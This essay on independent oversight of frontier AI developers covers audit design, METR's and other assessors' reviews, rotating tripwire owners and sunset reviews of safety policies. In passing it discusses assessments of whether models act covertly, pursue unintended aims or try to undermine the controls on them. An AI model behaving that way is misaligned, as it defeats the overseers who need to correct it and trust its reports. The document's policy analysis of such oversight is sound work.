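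The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with these back-checks earned more.

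Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. Back-checks found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

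The factories' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, a typical plant would now be cleaner than about 58 per cent of those under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. The trial's audits also had two advantages that AI audits lack. A second technician could measure the same chimney with the same instrument, and the reports went to a regulator that could shut a factory down.

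AI developers still choose who examines them. Payment is less of a problem at METR, which says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free usage. But even an unpaid evaluator can't easily risk losing the access it needs to do its job. A central body could assign evaluators at random, but few groups are qualified.

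Back-checks would be easier to copy. Suppose a company reports 100 test results and five are wrong. If an outside team reruns 20 tests chosen at random, its sample has a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. The team would need to choose the tests after the company had submitted its results. It would also need to set them up itself, because rerunning the company's software would reproduce any fault in it.

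### When auditors check the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the classic argument against relying on audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Since the 1980s, Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. There was too much work, and it was too specialised, for auditors to judge it all directly, so they checked the organisation's own control systems, asking whether a procedure existed and whether somebody had signed the form.

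Organisations responded by producing what auditors could check. In some, the paperwork had little connection with the real work, which didn't change. In others, staff worked to satisfy the paperwork and neglected whatever it did not measure. Either way, a clean audit reassured people but showed little about the work. Power also noticed that when an audited organisation failed, people usually demanded more auditing.

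An AI developer's safety committee could easily meet on schedule, keep excellent minutes and still approve results from a test that stopped being informative a year ago. The inspectors who passed 20 of 21 American nuclear units after the Minot flight also had many procedures to check.

The Gujarat trial is good evidence against Power's argument, at least where somebody can measure the thing that matters. The auditors there were already filling in forms, but the forms became more accurate and the factories became cleaner once someone else started repeating their measurements. Paperwork is also useful because, without a dated record of what a company decided and why, nobody can show later that the company broke its own rule.

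Power's argument is harder to answer for AI because much of what matters has no agreed measurement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that people were talking about auditing and verification before the science could support them. Companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor with nothing firm to measure will be tempted to check procedures instead, because questions about procedures can at least be answered.

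### Grading the written policies

Adequacy is the easiest of the three questions to study from outside. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of twelve companies in December 2025. Their 65 weighted criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

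Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A composite company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent. Most companies could therefore do much better by copying each other, but even the composite would fall well short of the standard. The gap was widest for governance, where the composite scored 75 per cent and the median company 20. Governance is also where AI companies could learn the most from older industries. For analysing and evaluating risk, the composite scored only 39 per cent.

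Several of the weaknesses would make a tripwire hard to audit. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. An auditor could not establish that a company had broken a promise to consider something. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all of them scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

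These grades apply to documents, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful company with a vague one, which is close to what Power feared. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, that they scored the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that the scoring involves judgement. Grades also go out of date, as when Anthropic replaced the top-scoring policy about two months later.

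### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's policy provides for outside checks on the other two questions. An outside review about once a year covers the company's procedures. Its trustees can also demand outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which cover its reasoning as well.

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reasoning, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had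 seen only the report's evidence, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. A compliance audit would have confirmed that Anthropic published a Risk Report as promised, without assessing the report's reasoning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made a broader case. Its section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rested on eight claims. The first was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The section concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

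Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

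This favourable verdict will soon be out of date, because a more capable model removes the main reason for it. Methods that might miss a higher risk could also produce the same reassuring report after the risk had risen. The review was fairly light too, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions when Anthropic reviewed their text.

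METR had much more access for its November work on whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the AI research threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger under review. But readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's reading of the hidden evidence, which both METR and Anthropic's researchers found hard to interpret.

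On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reported that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. This is a clear improvement on the terms METR had agreed to for the October review.

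*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

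METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The complaint that it lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can publish an unfavourable finding but can't stop a launch. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks, unlike AI companies, can't dismiss the people who examine them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

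In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four questions, all about whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone could tell. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and also intends to assess the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models,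 will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

The terms of an audit matter as much as who conducts it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact confidential information.

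Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is bad for a tripwire, because companies usually have a model in-house before releasing it, so the first crossing is likely to happen while the model is still internal. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, including those about internal models.

Transluce must take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI first, and can then take it to executives and finally to the same committee. This arrangement is sensible if the committee is willing and able to overrule the company. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) warned that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access for proper oversight, but conceded that much of the relevant information isn't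 public.

An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing something it learned from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

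OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods are common in auditing because someone who hopes to work for a company next month has a reason to go easy on it now. Another rule delays the publication of findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems first. That is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but much less so for a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, which the public has an interest in knowing before the launch.

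Critics focused on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary pilot but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

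OpenAI chose to start with alignment and safeguards, so none of the four assignments is to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Access alone would not close this gap, although the assessors might happen to notice if OpenAI wrongly concluded that a model was below Critical for biology.

### What the law requires

California and New York require much less outside checking than these voluntary arrangements provide. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they could lawfully report that none were. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement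 before the final vote.

Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027. It does not require an independent audit either, although an early draft did.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search properly and cannot find anyone suitable. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules. It can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access. Of the three, the EU's system is the closest to an audit that a company cannot decline, but it covers the model and the company's legal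 duties, so it does not guarantee that anyone will check every promise in a voluntary policy.

The choice of document matters in California too. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic also has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on models used in-house. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. An official who audited only the compliance framework could find no problems without reading the policy that contains the tripwires.

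### Why a clean audit proves little about the response

Under an if-then commitment, a company might promise to halt if a model crosses a threshold. The company cannot break that promise until a model crosses the threshold, so an auditor who checks compliance before then will find no violations, whether the company has spent years preparing to halt or has forgotten the promise.

Suppose a policy contains twenty duties. Fourteen apply whenever the company tests a model. The other six, the ones that would protect people, apply only after a model crosses a tripwire. Until that happens, an auditor who finds no breaches can truthfully report compliance with all twenty, although the company has carried out only fourteen.

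The auditor can read the halt plan, of course, but reading it changes the odds very little. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the response would fail. A review of the documents comes back clean 90 per cent of the time if the response works and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't, because a broken response can have a tidy plan. After a clean review, the chance that the response would fail is:

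(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.32 / 0.86 ≈ 0.37

The clean audit lowers the estimated chance of failure from 40 to 37 per cent. Five years of clean audits would lower it only to 27 per cent, and that figure assumes each audit is independent evidence, which is optimistic when the same people review much the same plan every year.

Suppose the auditor picks a running training job and asks the company to stop it and prove that it has stopped. If a working response passes this check 90 per cent of the time and a broken one 20 per cent, a pass lowers the chance that the response is broken from 40 to about 13 per cent. The numbers are invented, but a pass is stronger evidence when a broken response would rarely pass, and a broken response can easily pass a document review.

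Auditors can learn more by asking for evidence that exists before a tripwire is crossed. They can review the raw record of the last drill, including the faults it found, and check a few of the repairs. They can phone the deputy who is supposed to have authority on a Sunday. They can ask which customers would lose access under a halt, who would tell them, and whether the finance department has ever estimated the cost. If it hasn't, the company's executives have probably never seriously considered paying it.

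## Rotating ownership

An auditor may spend only a few weeks a year at a company, so for the rest of the year a tripwire depends on its owner, the employee who maintains the tests and plans and reports worrying results to decision-makers. Some organisations rotate jobs like this on a schedule, even if nothing has gone wrong.

After three years without an alarm, a tripwire's owner may have stopped expecting one. The owner may also know the model-builders too well to challenge their explanations for an odd score. A successor has no past decisions to defend and is more likely to ask why the test works as it does, but won't know what nobody wrote down, such as which test gives false alarms. If the company leaves the job empty, it loses the old owner's knowledge without gaining a fresh view.

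### What happens when auditors rotate

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from audits of company accounts. American rules require the audit partner, the senior accountant who leads an audit, to step down after five consecutive years and stay away from the client for another five.

China has a similar five-year limit. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Outsiders normally see only the final accounts, so they can't tell what the auditor changed. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look, and also in the departing partner's last year. Partners apparently took more care when they knew that a colleague would soon be reading their files.

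American data show much less benefit. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) followed 3,333 clients of six large audit firms through 3,852 changes of partner from 2008 to 2014. It checked many signs of audit quality, including later corrections to the accounts and faults that inspectors found. On average, quality did not decline over a partner's five-year term, and a new partner brought little improvement, even though the sample was large enough to reveal quite small effects. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change, possibly because some new partners found old mistakes.

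Other studies conflict too, and local conditions may explain part of the disagreement. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) found that audit quality improved after rotation at 273 Chinese companies, most of all in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. It did not improve where the law was more developed or a few large firms dominated. American auditors face inspections and the threat of expensive lawsuits, so they may stay careful for five years even without a successor to worry about. The owner of a tripwire faces much weaker outside checks, so the Chinese results are more relevant, although audit partners at least don't work for the company they examine.

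Rotation takes extra work even when audit quality does not fall. Gipper and colleagues found that new partners spent more hours on the audit in their first year. At large, complex clients, the extra hours came in the year before the change instead, which suggests the new partner was already "shadowing" the old one. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, adds that changes seemed more disruptive when several team members were new to the client at once.

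### How organisations forget

An organisation can lose knowledge while it is still doing the work. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Aircraft makers normally need fewer hours of labour for each successive plane as their workers learn. Lockheed's hours per plane fell at first, but rose after it cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4 per cent of its accumulated experience each month. At that rate, 61 per cent would be left after a year without production, and 23 per cent after three years. Experience with one version of the plane also carried over only partly to the next.

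This involves more than individual skills fading, because workers also leave and take what they know with them. The 4 per cent figure is specific to one aircraft factory, but the partial carry-over of experience between versions should worry anyone who tests AI models, since every new model is a new version.

The American nuclear weapons programme forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 submarine warhead. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and closed the factory in the 1990s. By 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

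The agency knew about this risk from the start. It planned to open a new factory in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and to practise in a surviving pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered developing a substitute. But the factory opened about a year late, and the pilot plant did less work than planned. The agency shelved the substitute until 2007, partly because it had made Fogbank before and felt sure it could do so again, although its review of an earlier warhead project had warned against that assumption.

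In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the agency finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. The problems cost $69 million, including $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians on standby. GAO blamed the late opening of the factory as well as lost knowledge.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a 2009 article from Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, which said that staff had rebuilt the process from historical records. The article explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s did not know the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes from them would have left it out. In a statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control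 and Non-Proliferation, the agency later replied that such difficulties were normal when restarting complex production, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

Good records are still very valuable. Staff at the Rocky Flats plant, which made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads before it closed, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) relies on those documents decades later.

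### How long an owner should serve

The trade-off has the same form as the choice of a proof-test interval. Let k be the readiness that each handover costs, measured in years of an experienced owner's work, and let an owner's effectiveness fall by a share a with each year in the job. If owners serve for T years, the average loss is

k/T + aT/2, which is smallest when T = √(2k/a).

If a handover loses six weeks' work (k = 0.125) and complacency adds 4 percentage points to the loss each year (a = 0.04), the best term is two and a half years, with an average loss of 10 per cent. One-year terms would lose 14.5 per cent and five-year terms 12.5 per cent, so the exact length makes only a modest difference. Better records would shorten the best term, to about 21 months if they halved the work lost in a handover.

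Nobody has measured k or a for an AI developer. If a is close to zero, as the American audit data suggest for the first five years, a company gains almost nothing by rotating early. The formula also leaves out the extra care that Lennox and colleagues found just before a handover, which favours shorter terms. It also assumes that the successor starts at once, but with these numbers a ten-month gap does as much harm as nearly seven handovers.

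### Who has owned the thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness team runs the company's capability tests and maintains its framework. The company announced the team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, and less than a year later moved him to work on AI reasoning (TechCrunch, *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 but left the role in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications. In late December 2025, OpenAI was advertising the job at more than $500,000 a year (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). Sam Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro would fill it (post reproduced in VOI, *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*).

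| Period | Head of Preparedness | OpenAI's thresholds in that period |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | First framework published |
| July 2024 to spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Second framework prepared |
| Spring 2025 to February 2026 | Apparently no permanent head | High for biology declared |
| From February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro appointed | High, then Critical, for cybersecurity; High for self-improvement |

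Neither of the first two heads stayed a full year, and both had left the role by the time OpenAI declared a model High for biology in July 2025. OpenAI still declared the crossing, so the gap in leadership didn't disable the tripwire. Other staff presumably covered the work, and the Safety Advisory Group could still review the results, but it is harder to know what went undone in those months.

These changes were turnover, not rotation, because OpenAI had set no date for them and had no permanent successor ready in 2025. TechCrunch also noted that other safety executives had left the company or moved to different work. When several people leave at about the same time, the new owner has fewer colleagues who can explain what is missing from the files. Early departures can also be a warning sign. Gipper and colleagues found that when a partner left an audit early without an obvious reason, such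 as retirement, the accounts were more likely to have needed correction the year before. Nothing public suggests that poor work explains the moves at OpenAI, but a board should ask why the owner of a tripwire is leaving.

Scandinaro came from Anthropic, where he had also worked on AI safety. When he was appointed, he wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Someone hired from a rival brings a fresh view and knows how another company does the job, but needs time to learn how the new employer's tests behave.

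Anthropic has kept the equivalent job among its founders. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's scaling policy and, under the October 2024 version, decided jointly with the chief executive whether a model had crossed a threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and then chief technology officer, held the post for the policy's first year. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. A founder knows the company well and is hard to push aside, but also has a lot of money at stake in a launch. A founder who helps run the research is also, in effect, checking his own work. Passing the job between founders does more to preserve knowledge than to bring in a new perspective.

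### One-year terms on OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI schedules rotation in its Safety Advisory Group by giving members renewable one-year terms. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leaders should balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives" when they choose members. The chair, who makes any final decisions for the group, is also expected to rotate but has no fixed term.

The aim is sensible, but the framework sets no limit on reappointments and no minimum time away. Leaders could therefore keep the same members for a decade or replace all of them in one year. Because leaders decide on renewals, a short renewable term also gives members a reason to please the people whose launches they may advise against. A three-year term with no reappointment would remove that pressure. If the company wants former members back, it could require some years away first, as American audit rules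 do. That may not be enough to restore independence. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation*, which used Chinese data, found that partners who returned to former clients tended to treat them more favourably.

### A handover that tests the written record

When a tripwire changes owners, the company can test whether its records are good enough. The incoming owner gets the policy, the test software and the files, and must run the tripwire from these alone for two weeks. The outgoing owner steps in only if there is a real alarm. A third person lists every question the new owner wanted to ask, since each one points to something missing from the records.

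The newcomer first reruns an old capability test on an archived copy of the model it was used on. In a hypothetical example, the recorded score is 44, but the newcomer gets 31 because the old owner always let the model make three attempts at each problem and never wrote this down. If the warning level is 50, a later model that would have scored 58 under the old method might score only 45 under the new one, and the company would miss the warning. The newcomer could not have discovered the extra attempts by reading the instructions, just as reading the Fogbank records did not reveal the impurity.

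The second task is to judge an old borderline result without seeing what the company decided at the time. If the newcomer reaches a different conclusion, the record may lack part of the reasoning, or the old owner may have become too lenient. The two of them should work out which before the old owner leaves. Finally, the newcomer has to find and reach everyone who would carry out a halt.

Shadowing is still useful, but it should come after these two weeks. If the old owner is available from the first day, he or she will answer the successor's questions, and no one will notice what is missing from the files. The company should also avoid scheduling the exercise just before a launch. The successor should already know how to test models, because otherwise a failure could be due to inexperience as easily as to a fault in the record.

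A company can keep a good tripwire owner and still get some of the benefit of rotation every year. American bank regulators have long encouraged banks to make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off, because many frauds come to light when someone else does the work. The tripwire's owner could take the same break while a deputy does the job from the files.

Staggered terms ensure that someone in the group was there the last time a tripwire was crossed. In a group of six with three-year terms, two members could leave each year. If the last crossing was eighteen months ago, two to four of the six will have been there for it. If all six terms ended on the same day, the average number would be the same, but half the time none would have been there. OpenAI could get a similar effect while keeping its one-year terms by reappointing about two-thirds of the group each year and never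 letting a new chair start alongside a mostly new group.

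## Sunset reviews

A new owner may notice that a threshold is out of date, but usually can't change it alone. The company has to review the policy, and most companies intend to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updating among the features these policies share. If an ordinary periodic review doesn't take place, the old rule stays in force. Under a sunset review, the rule lapses or changes on a set date unless someone renews it.

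### Why the default matters more than the date

The default can point in either direction, and people can take the review seriously or not.

| | Serious review | Perfunctory or missed review |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lapses by default | People renew what is useful and drop the rest | The protection ends although nobody decided to end it |
| Rule tightens by default | People update the threshold before the stricter rule takes effect | The developer works under a stricter rule until it does the review properly |

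Whether a safety rule lapses or continues by default makes little difference if people carry out the reviews. The default matters only when people neglect them, and a better review date can't fix that. Suppose a company misses one review in five. A rule that lapses by default and comes up for review every year has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five years (0.8⁵), however good it is. If the company reviews it every six months instead, the chance falls to 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰), because there are more reviews to miss.

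The default also determines who wants the review to happen. If a safety rule lapses when no review takes place, an executive who dislikes it only has to let the date pass. If the rule tightens instead, the people planning the next launch have a reason to get the review done.

An American programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists lapsed this way, though hardly anyone in Congress had voted to end it. Congress had given the programme an expiry date and postponed that date several times. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked quick passage and the Senate left for its summer break. Federal officials lost the power to enforce security rules at about 3,200 high-risk sites, and two years later Congress had still not restored it.

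Automatic expiry makes more sense for a power than for a protection, because whoever wants to keep the power then has to justify it. The best-known American sunset rule was based on this idea.

### Emergencies that never end

In the 1970s, a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the bank closures of 1933. Together they gave the president about 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires two kinds of review, only one of which has a set outcome if no one acts.

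Only the president's review has a default outcome. A national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The notice can be a page long and needs nobody else's approval. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the hostages in Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025, when more than forty emergencies were in force.

The other review requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. For more than forty years, neither house did. Opponents of the trade embargo on Nicaragua argued in court that the emergency behind it had therefore expired, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that a missed meeting did not end an emergency. Congress kept skipping the meetings because doing so had no consequences.

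The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made such arrangements invalid. When Congress finally voted in 2019 to end an emergency, the one President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, he vetoed the resolution. In March 2025 the House voted not to count the remaining days of its session as calendar days, which stopped the countdown that could have forced a vote on the emergency behind tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China.

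The act did some good. It ended the four old emergencies, and in 2023 Congress used it to end the Covid-19 emergency with President Biden's signature. But its default of annual expiry is weak because the president, who benefits from renewal, also grants it and can do so with almost no effort. An AI company that could renew its thresholds with a one-line statement would be in the same position.

### State sunset laws

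Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. It gave state agencies expiry dates, so that legislators would have to examine each agency and vote to keep it. By 1981, 36 states had similar laws. The political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed them in 1990 and found that twelve had since repealed or suspended theirs. North Carolina gave up after four years. Reviews took legislators and staff a lot of time, the occupations the agencies regulated lobbied hard, and few agencies disappeared.

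Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977. Most agencies come up for review about every twelve years. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public employs professional staff, who study the agency and publish recommendations before a public hearing. The legislature has abolished more than 90 agencies, though it moved the work of over half of them elsewhere.

Sunset reviews are probably more useful for changing agencies than for abolishing them. An agency's supporters need a bill to keep it alive, and the commission's recommended changes go into that bill. The threat of expiry therefore gives the reviewers leverage that an ordinary report would lack.

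A sunset deadline also gives other people leverage. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses doctors, because the lieutenant governor held back the bill to force a special session on unrelated matters. He got the session, and legislators renewed the board. Two years later they failed to renew the board that licenses plumbers, and the governor kept it running with emergency powers he held because of Hurricane Harvey, which had struck in 2017.

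Sunset reviews seldom end a rule that an organised group wants to keep. In 2015, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons looked for occupations that a state had stopped licensing. They found only eight cases in forty years, and some of those states later brought the licences back.

One of the eight was in Colorado, which let its licensing of funeral directors lapse in the early 1980s. In 2023, investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in the state, and legislators voted the next year to restore licensing. When a safety rule lapses, the harm can take far longer to appear than a review cycle lasts. Licensing might not have prevented this case, though, and four decades without it may have saved honest businesses some trouble.

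This record is better evidence about legislatures than about companies. A legislature has hundreds of members, and some of them will object if a useful agency is about to disappear. Few people inside an AI company can object to a policy change as independently.

### What companies and laws require

None of the main review duties for AI developers is a true sunset, because the threshold stays unchanged if a company misses a review.

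| Document | When a review is due | What the company must disclose about changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | At least once a year | No duty stated |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | No fixed date | New text by the day it takes effect, with the differences recorded |
| California, SB 53 | At least once a year | New text and a justification, within 30 days of a material change |
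| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | At least once a year | Much the same as California |
| EU code of practice | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate | A log of how and why it changed, for the EU's AI Office |

OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" its framework, but the text doesn't require OpenAI to say that it has held a review or what it concluded.

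OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European law, has stricter rules. It commits OpenAI to an assessment at least every 12 months, which should consider new model capabilities, incidents elsewhere in the industry and better safeguards. OpenAI must publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and present them to a board committee. But OpenAI (2026) explained that the older framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. The company may therefore be free to loosen those extra practices without giving a public reason.

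Anthropic has no review date for its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes "as needed", and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. For a time, Anthropic tied reviews to events. In its first policy, the company promised to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, saying that thresholds don't naturally come in levels. It promised at the same time to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy contains neither promise.

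An event can be a better trigger for a review than a date, because it comes when the evidence changes. The EU code has the most sensible of the five schedules, since it uses both and applies whichever comes first.

California's law allows fines for failing to publish a required document or for breaking one's own framework, but it doesn't list a missed annual review separately. A developer that writes the review into its framework, as OpenAI has, is therefore more exposed to a fine for missing it than one that leaves it out.

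### Promised intervals and actual dates

| Version | Date | Time since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 1 | December 2023 | |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | 16 months |
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 13 months |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 5½ months |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 9½ months |
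| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 6 weeks |

The company without a review date revised its policy eight times in under three years, while the company that promised an annual review had published one revision by autumn 2026. Promising a review date evidently had little to do with how often either company revised its policy.

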